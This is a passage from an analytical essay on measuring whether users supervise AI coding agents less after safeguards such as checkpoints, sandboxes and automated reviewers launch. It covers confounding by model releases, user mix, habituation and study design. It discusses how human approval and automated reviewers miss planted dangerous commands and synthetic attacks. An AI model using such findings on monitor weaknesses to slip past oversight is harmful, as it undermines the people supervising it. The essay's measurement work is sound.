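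Jin and Vasserman had no claims data from before drivers joined the insurer, so they used the period after monitoring as the baseline. Drivers chose whether to take part, but the programme largely determined when monitoring ended, so the end was unlikely to coincide with a change in drivers' plans. A company studying AI agents could get the same advantage by offering an optional safeguard for a fixed trial period and checking whether users become more careful when it ends. The company would have to leave other protections in place, and habits that outlast the safeguard would make the estimated effect too small.

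The same worry applies to the drivers, who might have permanently learned to drive more safely. Jin and Vasserman looked for this using earlier speeding violations and found no clear sign. They also repeated the comparison in later periods, when nobody was being monitored, and the two groups' claims changed by nearly the same amount.

Another concern was that about 27 percent of drivers who started monitoring did not finish. Nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period, and the main analysis counts them as unmonitored. If they left because they found they couldn't drive more safely, the estimate for those who stayed would be too high. Claims don't seem to have caused drivers to leave, since only 13 of more than 10,000 claims among monitored drivers fell within a week of a driver leaving. The main comparison also excluded drivers who stayed with the insurer for less than 18 months,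 which removed 46 percent of the data.

Jin and Vasserman warn that drivers who declined monitoring may be less able to change how they drive, so the effect on all drivers would probably be smaller than 30 percent.

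## When the model improves at the same time

Vendors often release a safeguard and a better model together, so a before-and-after comparison can misattribute the model's effects to the safeguard, even when users don't choose the safeguard themselves. According to Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (2025), Claude Code gained checkpoints on September 29, 2025, along with a new default model, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic told users that checkpoints let them pursue "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks", and a better model encourages such tasks too. If people delegated riskier work that October, either change could be the reason.

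### What a better model changes by itself

Users may reasonably check a model less if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of an old model's irreversible actions are harmful and people miss 80 percent of those, so 0.8 percent of the actions cause harm. A new model halves the harmful share to 0.5 percent, and people check less and miss 95 percent of the harmful actions. Now about 0.48 percent of the actions cause harm, so users are safer even though they supervise less closely.

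Users can also trust a new model too much. A model that writes better code may be just as likely to delete the wrong records, so people who stop checking deletions because they like its code are making a mistake. But this overtrust isn't risk compensation, because the safeguard didn't cause it. The right counterfactual is the same users with the new model but without the safeguard.

Some measures change even if users make the same choices. On Cursor's benchmark of tasks from real coding sessions, Opus 5.5 takes an average of 54 steps per task at its medium effort setting and 185 at its maximum. If every task included two irreversible steps, they would make up 3.7 percent of steps at the medium setting and 1.1 percent at the maximum. A new model may also ask fewer questions or trigger different permission prompts. The old model might edit 20 files one by one, while the new one writes and runs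 a single script that edits them all. The user then sees 2 prompts instead of 20, and each takes longer to read.

An analyst can measure these mechanical changes by running the same stored requests on both models in a test environment. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) used this approach with two versions of the image generator DALL-E. The researchers assigned each user one version, then ran both groups' prompts on both versions. They isolated the model's effect by comparing the two versions' results on prompts written for the older one, and the effect of users adapting their prompts by comparing the two groups' results on the newer version. Adaptation accounted for a substantial share of the improvement.

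Replaying old requests can't show what users will try next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that both write usable routine emails 90 percent of the time. The newer model's emails are more often excellent, so users start giving it difficult ones. It writes usable difficult emails 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the older model. But because it receives many more difficult requests, its overall success rate is 81 percent, compared with 87 percent for the older model. Similarly, a safer agent could cause more harm per action because people give it riskier work.

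A better model can also hide risk compensation. In the earlier example, the offset share was 26 percent. If a new model had also cut the harmful share of irreversible actions from 1 to 0.7 percent, about 2 harms would have occurred instead of 2.85. An analyst who still used the old model's error rate in the prediction would report an offset share of 8 percent. Using the new model's error rate throughout gives 26 percent again.

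### Does smooth growth rule out the model?

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if capability were the only cause, each release should have produced a sharp jump, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product also contributed.

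That is a reasonable argument against capability as the only cause, but better models may still have contributed. People may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. Suppose each release eventually lengthens the average turn by 6 minutes, but users adjust at different times, spread evenly over six weeks. The average then rises by 1 minute a week. If a new model comes out every six weeks, the chart shows a straight line with no jumps, even though the models caused all the growth.

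There is some evidence of such a delay. Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, reports on 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. Developers first used better models to do more work of similar complexity, and began giving them more complex tasks four to six weeks later. Over the whole period, high-complexity messages increased by 68 percent and low-complexity ones by 22 percent. The length of the delay is uncertain, because most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study, and Anthropic had released two more models in February. The figures come from Cursor's own data and have no comparison group.

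Users can also adopt a new version gradually. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) notes that people who run a program on their own computers receive a change only when they update, so the number of users on a new version grows over time. The seven-day rolling average in Anthropic's chart can't explain months of smooth growth, because it would spread a sudden jump over only a week.

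The period also contained few releases. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the very start, so the chart has almost no earlier data against which a jump would show. Haiku 4.5, a small model, followed in October, and Opus 4.5 in November. Even if users responded to Opus 4.5 immediately, the change could be hard to see, because a better model may finish the same work faster. If it takes 20 percent less time for the same work and users give it 25 percent more to do, turns stay the same length.

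Checkpoints also launched at the start of the period. A slow response to them would look as smooth as a slow response to a model, so the chart can't rule out risk compensation either.

But behaviour can change abruptly. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, that the share of Cursor developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10 to about 40 percent in a month. The rise coincided with the releases of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but Cursor also changed its approval settings in late May, so an analyst would need weekly figures to separate the possible causes. Still, if users sometimes respond to a model this quickly, the lack of a jump in Anthropic's chart is at least weak evidence against a large, immediate effect.

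Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, or 39 percent. The drop could reflect fewer failures rather than less vigilance. If the success rate had risen from 30 to 60 percent, for example, failures would have fallen by about 43 percent, and people who stepped in after every failure would have done so about 43 percent less often. The comparison is rough because the success figure covers only the hardest tasks and the intervention figure covers all sessions. Claude also graded the tasks' difficulty and success, so any change in the grading model could have affected the result.

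### Few periods without a new model

A study that compares the four weeks before a safeguard's launch with the four weeks after it needs eight weeks without a new model. Such periods are now rare. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. On this index, 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These changes matter most for products such as Cursor that offer models from many companies. But Epoch counts a new leader however small the increase in the estimated score, so users may not notice every change.

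A product that uses only one company's models has slightly more time between model releases. Epoch's table gives release dates for eight Claude models, from Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, to Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Only two of the seven gaps between them lasted at least eight weeks. To have four weeks without a model release both before and after launching a safeguard, Anthropic would have had to launch it between December 22 and January 8 or between March 17 and 19. The first of these periods includes Christmas and New Year. If the analyst also left out the first six weeks after each release, to let users adjust to the new model, a gap would have to last 14 weeks, but the longest lasted just over ten.

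### Crossing the model with the safeguard

A company can separate the two effects by assigning them independently. In this invented experiment, each developer randomly gets either the old or the new model and, in a separate draw, either gets checkpoints or doesn't. The table gives each group's auto-approve rate:

| | Old model | New model | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without checkpoints | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
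| With checkpoints | 33% | 43% | +10 points |
| Effect of checkpoints | +3 points | +7 points | |

If the company had given everyone both changes on the same day, the rate would have risen from 30 to 43 percent. An analyst comparing the rates before and after would attribute all 13 points to checkpoints. But the improved model alone adds 6 points, checkpoints alone add 3, and the remaining 4 are an interaction, an extra effect that occurs only when users have both. Perhaps some people stop approving each action only when they believe both that the agent rarely fails and that they can undo its mistakes.

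A safeguard's effect could plausibly depend on the model it is used with. Anthropic says that its automated reviewer makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Opus 5, running for hours. A safeguard's effect on an older model may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the next one.

Interactions are also hard to measure. If users' auto-approve rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and users are independent, detecting the 7-point effect with 80 percent power takes about 290 users per group. Detecting the 4-point interaction takes about 1,770 in each of the four groups. A company that is about to retire the old model can run a much smaller test by giving everyone the new model and randomly withholding only the safeguard. This test would measure the 7-point effect, which is the one that matters for the company's decision.

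### Other designs

**A group kept on a pinned model.** The company keeps a random group of users on one exact version of the old model while everyone else upgrades. In this example, all users then get checkpoints, and the rate in the pinned group rises from 30 to 33 percent. The new model can't explain that rise, but holidays and other outside events could. The result also applies only to the old model, where the effect is less than half of that on the new one. The company should make sure that users in the pinned group can't switch models and that the provider won't withdraw the old version during the study.

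**Staggered dates.** The company releases the model first and the safeguard later. In the example, the rate rises from 30 to 36 percent with the new model and then to 43 percent with checkpoints, so the company correctly attributes 7 points to checkpoints on the new model. But it has to leave enough time between the releases. If users take six weeks to respond fully to the model, at a steady pace, the rate will have reached only 32 percent after two weeks. If the company launched checkpoints then, it would eventually see the rate rise to 43 percent and attribute 11 points to checkpoints instead of 7.

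Some responses fade instead of growing. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users per group, in which a page announcing changes to an application reduced page views in the first week, but the effect was no longer significant by the end of the third. The company should therefore wait until the measures settle after a model release, however long that takes.

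If random groups receive the safeguard at different times and the improved model reaches everyone on the same day, the analyst can compare groups as in any staged rollout. But the safeguard's effect may change on the day the model arrives. In the example, it would rise from 3 to 7 points, which an analyst could mistake for users gradually learning to rely on checkpoints.

The analyst can compare sessions that used the same model version, with and without the safeguard. This works if the company assigns the model, but it can fail badly if users choose it, because developers match models to tasks. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about Cursor, presents Fable 5 as a model for the hardest 1 percent of problems and describes an engineer who studies why developers switch models partway through a task.

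Suppose users automatically approve 20 percent of actions on easy tasks, 40 percent on medium ones and 60 percent on hard ones, and each kind of task accounts for a third of all actions. Before the safeguard, they use the old model for easy and medium tasks and the new model for hard ones. Afterwards, they use the new model for medium tasks too.

| Auto-approve rate | Old model | New model | All actions |
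|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| After the safeguard | 20% | 50% | 40% |

Users approve actions on each kind of task exactly as before, but the rate falls by 10 points on both models, which makes them seem more cautious. The analyst can avoid this error by grouping users by the model the company assigned them, regardless of which one they used. Without random assignment, comparing similar tasks within each model version helps, but the logs will not record some differences between tasks.

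### Silent updates and upgraded reviewers

A vendor may also update a model without announcing it or changing the model's name, and users can respond to the update without noticing it. In an online experiment reported in *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), participants could not reliably tell a newer, more accurate model from an older one, but they spent longer considering positive or uncertain matches when they used the newer one. Review times in an agent study could likewise change with no visible cause.

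Analysts should record the exact model version and effort setting for every request, but these records won't show if the vendor changes the model without renaming it. A company can look for such changes by running a fixed set of tasks in a test environment every week. If the agent suddenly takes more steps or triggers different prompts, the model or the program around it has probably changed.

The safeguard itself may contain a model. Before making its automated reviewer the default, Anthropic worked with the AI safety company Apollo Research to find attacks that the reviewer missed, then gave the reviewer more information about the environment it was protecting. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results. Each upgrade changes how much harm the safeguard should prevent, even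 if users behave the same way.

The upgrade can hide an offset if the analyst doesn't update the prediction. In the earlier example, 6.4 harmful actions got past people before the launch and 11.4 did afterwards. A reviewer that misses 7 percent of the 11.4 lets about 0.8 through. An analyst who still assumes a miss rate of 12 percent will predict almost the same number and report an offset share of 0.5 percent, when the correct miss rate gives 6 percent.

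In Claude Code, repeated blocks return a session to manual approval, so a stricter reviewer can also send more sessions back to it. The auto-approve rate would then fall even if users were no more careful. The analyst should treat each reviewer version as a separate safeguard with its own start date, and run the old and new versions on the same stored actions to measure how their verdicts differ.

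## When the users and their tasks change

An average can also change because different people are using the product. In this invented example, a company compares its users' auto-approve rate before and after it launches a sandbox:

| | Share of users before | Rate before | Share of users after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 80% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| New users | 20% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
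| All users | | 36% | | 35% |

The rate rises by 5 points in both groups, but the overall rate falls by a point because new users, who approve more actions by hand, grow from a fifth of all users to half. An analyst who saw only the overall rate would conclude that people had become slightly more careful. The gap between the groups is realistic. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of them, compared with over 40 percent among people with about 750 sessions.

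### Separating behaviour from the mix

A standard decomposition divides the change into two parts. According to Sierminska, it goes back to a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago:

Change = Σ (average share × change in rate) + Σ (average rate × change in share)

Each average is the midpoint of the values before and after, and each sum runs over the groups. The first sum measures the change within groups, and the second measures the effect of the changing mix:

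- Within groups: (0.65 × 5) + (0.35 × 5) = +5 points
- Mix: (42.5 × −0.30) + (22.5 × 0.30) = −6 points

Using midpoints is a convention, and the choice of shares affects the result when the groups change by different amounts. Suppose the rate had risen by 10 points among experienced users and stayed the same among new users. The overall rate would still have gone from 36 to 35 percent, but the change within groups would be 8 points with the old shares, 5 with the new ones and 6.5 with the midpoints. A study of how the people present at launch responded should use the old shares.

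The decomposition doesn't identify causes. A new model could have produced the 5 points, and the sandbox could have attracted the new users behind the −6. A trait can also strongly predict behaviour without explaining a change over time. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race, which may help predict who is poor but explains little of a change in the poverty rate if the racial mix has stayed nearly the same.

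Anthropic (2026) made a similar split in its June Economic Index report, comparing products instead of dates. Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the decisions on the same kinds of task, and the rest came from differences in the tasks they asked for.

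### Growth, holidays and weekends

The longest turns in Claude Code grew until early January 2026, then shortened somewhat from the middle of the month. Anthropic offers two hypotheses and thinks the cause was probably a combination of these and other factors. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in more varied sessions. People also returned from holidays, so they may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks.

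The first hypothesis could explain a decline even if existing users changed nothing. Anthropic's measure is the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds. If newcomers double the number of turns but run none of the longest ones, the measure falls to the length that one in 500 of the existing users' turns exceeds. Growth in users can also hide an increase in turn length. Anthropic considers the stable median turn to be what one would expect when many inexperienced users arrive, so existing users' typical turns may have lengthened without changing the median. Redrawing the chart for accounts opened before January would help to test both ideas.

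A single shift in usage can have several causes. Anthropic (2026) reports in its March Economic Index that coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. Winter breaks explain some of the drop in coursework, and a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. Students return when term starts, but casual users may stay, so a seasonal adjustment would remove only part of the change.

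Users' tasks also change over shorter cycles. In the June report, personal use rose from about 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. In Claude Code, work on backend architecture and data storage fell at weekends, while quantitative trading and gaming projects increased. Tax-related conversations in the US were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on April 16. If a company launched a safeguard on April 16 for an agent that files tax returns, irreversible actions would fall regardless of what users thought of the safeguard.

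### How Claude Code's users and tasks differ

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people, shows how far the mix of work can move in seven months:

| Share of sessions | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software (deploying, configuring, monitoring) | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

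The estimated price of hiring someone on a freelance marketplace to do the average session's work rose by 27 percent. Among people outside software jobs, use grew fastest in management, sales and legal occupations.

A shift towards operating software could raise the irreversibility mix by itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 percent of sessions that operate software include an irreversible action, compared with 1 percent of all others. With Anthropic's figures for the share of each kind of session, the overall rate would rise from 2.3 to 2.9 percent, even though neither kind became riskier.

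The study can't show whether existing users changed their work or new users brought different work. It has fewer than two sampled sessions per person, so its monthly figures mostly compare different people. It also can't show whether a safeguard contributed, such as the checkpoints added to Claude Code just before the data begin.

Users' expertise also affects how much the agent does per prompt. Claude rated how well each person understood the task at hand, so a senior engineer could count as a novice in an unfamiliar programming language. A typical prompt from a novice led to about 5 agent actions, and one from an expert to about 12. If more experts join, the number of actions per prompt will rise, which could look like weaker supervision.

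### Heavy users and long runs

In the same study, Claude took around 10 actions per prompt on average, but about 2 percent of sessions averaged more than 100 and about 1 in 2,300 averaged more than 500. In 100 sessions with equal numbers of prompts, if 98 average 10 actions per prompt and two average 150, those two account for 23 percent of all actions.

Automated jobs can distort the overall figures even more. In another invented example, 990 developers each run 500 agent actions a month, and ten others each run 50,000 through scheduled jobs. After a sandbox launches, the share of actions that are irreversible rises from 0.8 to 1.2 percent among the 990. It stays at 0.2 percent among the ten, who double their volume.

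| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible share of all actions | 0.50% | 0.53% |
| Average of users' own shares | 0.79% | 1.19% |
| Number of irreversible actions | 4,960 | 7,940 |

The share of all actions barely moves, although 99 percent of users are delegating riskier work. The average across users shows the change in behaviour, but the analyst still needs the number of irreversible actions to calculate harm.

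Short studies also overrepresent heavy users. Someone who uses an agent every day is certain to appear in a one-day sample, while someone who uses it one day a week has a 1 in 7 chance. If the two types are equally common, daily users make up 88 percent of the sample. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that heavy users can make a short experiment's result differ from what happens after the full release, and proposes a resampling method to correct for it.

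### Keeping the population the same

The simplest remedy is to follow a fixed cohort, such as everyone who was active in the two months before the company announced the safeguard. This keeps newcomers from affecting the result, but people who leave can still change it. Suppose half the cohort approves 20 percent of actions automatically and half approves 40 percent, for an average of 30 percent. If two-fifths of the more careful half then stop using the agent, the average rises to 32.5 percent even if nobody who stays changes their behavior. The analyst should report how many people left and how they had behaved before. The cohort also gains experience during the study, so the analyst still needs a comparison group.

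If the logs don't link users over time, the analyst can reweight the later users to match the earlier population. Each group's weight is its old share divided by its new one. In the first example, that is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 for experienced users and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 for new ones. The reweighted rate after the launch is 41 percent, 5 points above the original 36. Reweighting corrects only for traits that the logs record, and it fails if a group has disappeared. Publishing each group's rate and size lets readers apply their own weights.

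A comparison group does not remove the problem if its mix of users and tasks changes differently. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, give an example from research on Napster, the file-sharing service. Early internet users were younger, richer and more educated than those who came online later. A study that ignored this could overestimate how much Napster reduced music sales, because the later group included more households that would never have spent much on music.

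Many difference-in-differences methods assume that the population's makeup stays the same when each period samples different people. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) shows that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method also assumes this when used on such data. Sant'Anna and Xu offer an estimator that allows the makeup to change but is somewhat less precise, and a test that compares it with the usual estimator. Their estimator measures the effect on the people treated in the later period, so its estimate can differ from the effect on a cohort fixed before the launch.

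### When adjusting for tasks hides the response

An analyst could reweight tasks in the same way, so that the mix of tasks after a launch matches the mix before it. This can erase risk compensation from the results, because choosing riskier tasks is one of the main ways users respond to a safeguard.

Suppose a company gives a sandbox to a random half of its developers. With invented numbers, their tasks over the next month are:

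| | Without sandbox | With sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that involve production systems | 10% | 20% |
| Production tasks that call for an irreversible action | 20% | 20% |
| Other tasks that call for an irreversible action | 1% | 1% |
| All tasks that call for an irreversible action | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The sandbox raised the overall share by 1.9 points. An analyst who controls for task type compares results with and without the sandbox separately for production tasks and other tasks, finds no difference in either group, and reports an effect of zero.

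The adjusted result can have the wrong sign. Suppose half the production tasks in the sandbox group are ones people would otherwise have done themselves, and only 10 percent of these require an irreversible action. The share for all production tasks is then 15 percent, and the overall share is 3.8 percent, still 0.9 points higher than without the sandbox. But if the analyst adjusts the sandbox group to match the other group's task mix, its overall share falls to 2.4 percent, which is 0.5 points lower than without the sandbox, so the sandbox appears to have made people more cautious.

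Anthropic describes a similar selection problem in its session study. Among sessions that ran into trouble, experts recovered more often than novices. But experts ran into trouble less often, and when they did, the work tended to be harder. The estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the lowest level of expertise to the highest. Anyone who looks only at troubled sessions is therefore comparing novices on routine problems with experts on difficult ones.

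The mix of tasks also changes for reasons unrelated to a safeguard. A comparison group can account for those changes without hiding the safeguard's effect on task choice.

### What to adjust for

Analysts should adjust for traits fixed before the safeguard's announcement and not for choices that users make afterwards.

| Variable | Adjust? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, plan and experience before the announcement | Yes | The safeguard can't have changed them |
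| The user's task mix over several earlier months | Yes | It captures the kind of work the person does |
| Task type after the launch | No | Users may choose riskier tasks because of the safeguard |
| Permission mode or session length after the launch | No | Either may be part of the response |
| Model version after the launch | Only if the company assigns it | Users may choose a model to suit riskier work |

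Economists call a variable like task type after the launch a "bad control" because the treatment affects it and it also affects how the outcome would have changed without the treatment. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, agree that adjusting for the variable's later value biases the estimate, but they show that leaving the variable out can also be a mistake.

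For example, suppose operations engineers' irreversible share would rise by 0.4 points even without the sandbox, while other developers' share would stay the same. Operations engineers make up 75 percent of the people with a sandbox and 25 percent of those without one, and the sandbox itself raises the share by 0.2 points. The average then rises by 0.5 points in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so an unadjusted comparison gives an effect of 0.4 points, twice the true effect. Comparing people who did the same kind of work before the launch gives the correct 0.2 points.

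Using the earlier value works if, without the safeguard, people with the same earlier work would have gone on to do similar work in both groups. It also works if later changes in their work would not have affected the trend once the analyst accounted for their earlier work. If neither is plausible, Caetano and colleagues use further information from before the treatment to predict what the variable would have been without it. They used their methods to estimate the effect of job loss on earnings, where job loss also changes a worker's occupation. Their estimates were roughly 30 percent smaller than estimates that either included the later occupation or ignored occupation.

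Results by task type after the launch can still be useful to publish because they show whether people chose different tasks or supervised the same tasks less. But they describe where the change appeared and should not replace the estimate of the total effect.

### New users drawn in by the safeguard

A safeguard can also attract people who previously considered the agent too dangerous. Suppose 1,000 users each delegate 100 tasks a month, 2 percent of them irreversible. After a safeguard launches, these users raise that share to 2.5 percent, and the safeguard attracts 500 new users who each delegate 100 tasks a month, 6 percent of them irreversible. As in the earlier offset example, 1 percent of irreversible tasks are harmful, people miss 80 percent of the harmful ones, and the safeguard misses 25 percent.

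| | Irreversible tasks | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users, before | 2,000 | 16 |
| Existing users, predicted | 2,000 | 4 |
| Existing users, actual | 2,500 | 5 |
| New users, actual | 3,000 | 6 |

The existing users' offset share is (5 − 4) ÷ (16 − 4), or 8 percent. Adding the newcomers' harms would raise it to 58 percent. Only the first figure belongs in an estimate of the offset, because the newcomers had not used the agent before and so could not have changed how they used it.

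The newcomers may also be responding to lower perceived risk, and their six harms are real. A company should count those harms in the total harm its agent causes. But without the safeguard, many of these people would have done the same work by hand and made some mistakes of their own. The agent's logs contain no record of those mistakes, so they can't be used to measure how much harm the newcomers' decision to use the agent added. The study should therefore report the newcomers' harms separately.

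Some people who join after a launch do so for reasons other than the safeguard. A company could estimate how many join because of it by offering the agent to 10,000 employees who have never used it, giving a random half the version with the safeguard and telling them so in the invitation. If 600 people in that half start using the agent and 500 in the other half do, the safeguard attracted about 100 people, though the company can't identify which ones. A gap that large is about three standard deviations from an even split.

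The same kind of count can reveal a problem in an ordinary experiment. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) recommends that analysts check the ratio separately for first-time and returning users when group sizes differ from the planned ratio. An imbalance only among first-time users could mean the safeguard is changing who joins. The comparison between existing users would still be valid if the company had assigned them at random and the analyst included everyone on the original list.

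## When users gain experience or stop reading prompts

Even users in a fixed cohort gain experience over time, and experienced users tend to let an agent do more without checking. Approval rates can rise after a safeguard's launch for three reasons. Users may learn which jobs the agent does well and stop checking those. They may have seen so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them, which psychologists call habituation. Or they may check less because they feel protected by the safeguard, which is risk compensation.

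*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as the weakening of a response through repetition alone. Learning depends on how the agent's work turns out, but a habituated user can stop reading prompts even when the agent makes many mistakes.

| | Learning | Habituation | Risk compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When approval rises | Gradually, as users see more finished work | As users see more prompts, even within one session | After users hear about the safeguard or start to rely on it |
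| Which actions users check less | Those the agent has handled well | Any that produce similar prompts | Those users think the safeguard covers |
| After a break from prompts | No change | Attention partly recovers | No change |
| After the company removes the safeguard | No change | Depends on how many prompts users then see | Users check more |

In practice the patterns overlap, because people may also take months to rely on a safeguard. All three processes may occur in the same people. The survey by Salerno and colleagues found signs of both habituation and reliance on safeguards. It also found that 57 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation.

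### Anthropic's experience curves

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, the share of sessions with full auto-approval rose with experience, from about 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

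Anthropic also offers other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people finding the setting they would have preferred all along. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

The switch to auto-approval probably doesn't explain all the extra interruptions. Suppose auto-approved turns went from 20 to 40 percent of the total and the interruption rate in each mode stayed the same. Users would have to interrupt 21 percent of auto-approved turns and only 1 percent of the others to raise the overall rate from 5 to 9 percent.

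The curves also compare different people. They cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 new users always use full auto-approval and the other 800 never do. If 80 of the 200 and 120 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate rises from 20 percent among all new users to 40 percent among those who remain, although no user has changed their behavior. An analyst could detect this by plotting the rate only for users who reached 750 sessions, since it would already have been 40 percent in their first 50.

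The curves also can't serve as a baseline for how users behave without safeguards, because Claude Code gained checkpoints ten days after the sign-up period began. Part of the rise could come from users relying more on checkpoints.

### Habituation to security warnings

Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment, which was long enough to see habituation develop. Each weekday, students installed and ranked three Android apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions that the app supposedly requested. The researchers told participants to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and confirmed with a quiz that they knew which four.

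Participants rejected 87 percent of the apps with a forbidden permission at the start and 64 percent by the end. The rate fell even though they saw fewer than five warnings on an average day.

Participants could also have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. To see how much repetition mattered, Vance and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to warnings that kept changing colours, symbols or animations. Everyone had the same chance to learn that the apps were harmless, but the rejection rate fell from 87 to 76 percent with the changing warnings and from 87 to 55 percent with a fixed design. Changing the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline, which suggests that habituation caused at least that much. The remaining 11-point decline could come from habituation, learning or boredom with the study.

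The analysis left out the 32 of the original 134 participants who did not continue past the first seven days. If they were the least careful, the full group's decline may have been steeper.

Attention seemed to recover after a rest. After a day or more without warnings, participants' odds of rejecting a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high, although the 95 percent confidence interval runs from no change to almost five times as high. In a laboratory experiment with 15 people, participants' eyes settled on fewer points as warnings were repeated, but the number also partly recovered by the next day. The researchers also showed new images each day to distinguish habituation from general tiredness.

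A company could apply the same idea to an agent by randomly varying the look of its permission prompts. If users with the varied prompts catch dangerous commands more often, habituation is part of the problem.

Analysts should also count notifications other than prompts. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. A sandbox that removes many harmless prompts might therefore make people read the remaining ones more closely, which could hide risk compensation.

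### The test with planted commands

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one permission prompt per session with a dangerous command. The results also include catch rates for different points in a session. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered, and approving the command ran nothing dangerous.

Users caught 13.6 percent of the commands overall, but the rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed at about 89 percent.

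The decline looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results for early and late commands come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers, they might have missed the command wherever it appeared. Tiredness or eagerness to finish could also have contributed.

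Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers at each stage either. If only 60 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, a 5 percent catch rate would mean three people caught it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 percent.

Even if habituation caused the whole decline, it would explain few of the misses. If testers had caught 17 percent of the commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, avoiding only 36 of the 910 misses. Most of the misses had some other cause, although testers may have brought habits from earlier work.

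People can approve unwanted actions without seeing many prompts first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through only 18 actions in about 15 minutes, and they explicitly approved most of the actions in which the assistant overstepped.

The artificial setting of Anthropic's test could bias the result in either direction. Testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. But they may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands in their own work.

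Anthropic also stood to benefit from a low human score, because it used the test to justify making its own reviewer the default. In an earlier article, Anthropic more cautiously called the reviewer "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

The earlier article also reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, while the August announcement reported 97 percent. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate fell by more than half. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could a better model or a change in who still used manual approval once the reviewer was available.

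### Experience, calendar and cohort effects

An analyst might want to separate the effect of experience from two others. Calendar effects, such as a new model, change everyone's behaviour on the same date. Cohort effects are lasting differences between people who signed up at different times. The difficulty is that, for every user:

Time since sign-up = today's date − sign-up date

If experience is measured as time since sign-up, users who signed up on the same date have the same experience on any given day. It is therefore impossible to compare users with different amounts of experience while holding both the sign-up date and the calendar date fixed. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem.

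Let E be the months since sign-up, T the current month and S the month of sign-up. If each has a straight-line effect on the auto-approve rate:

Rate = constant + aE + bT + cS

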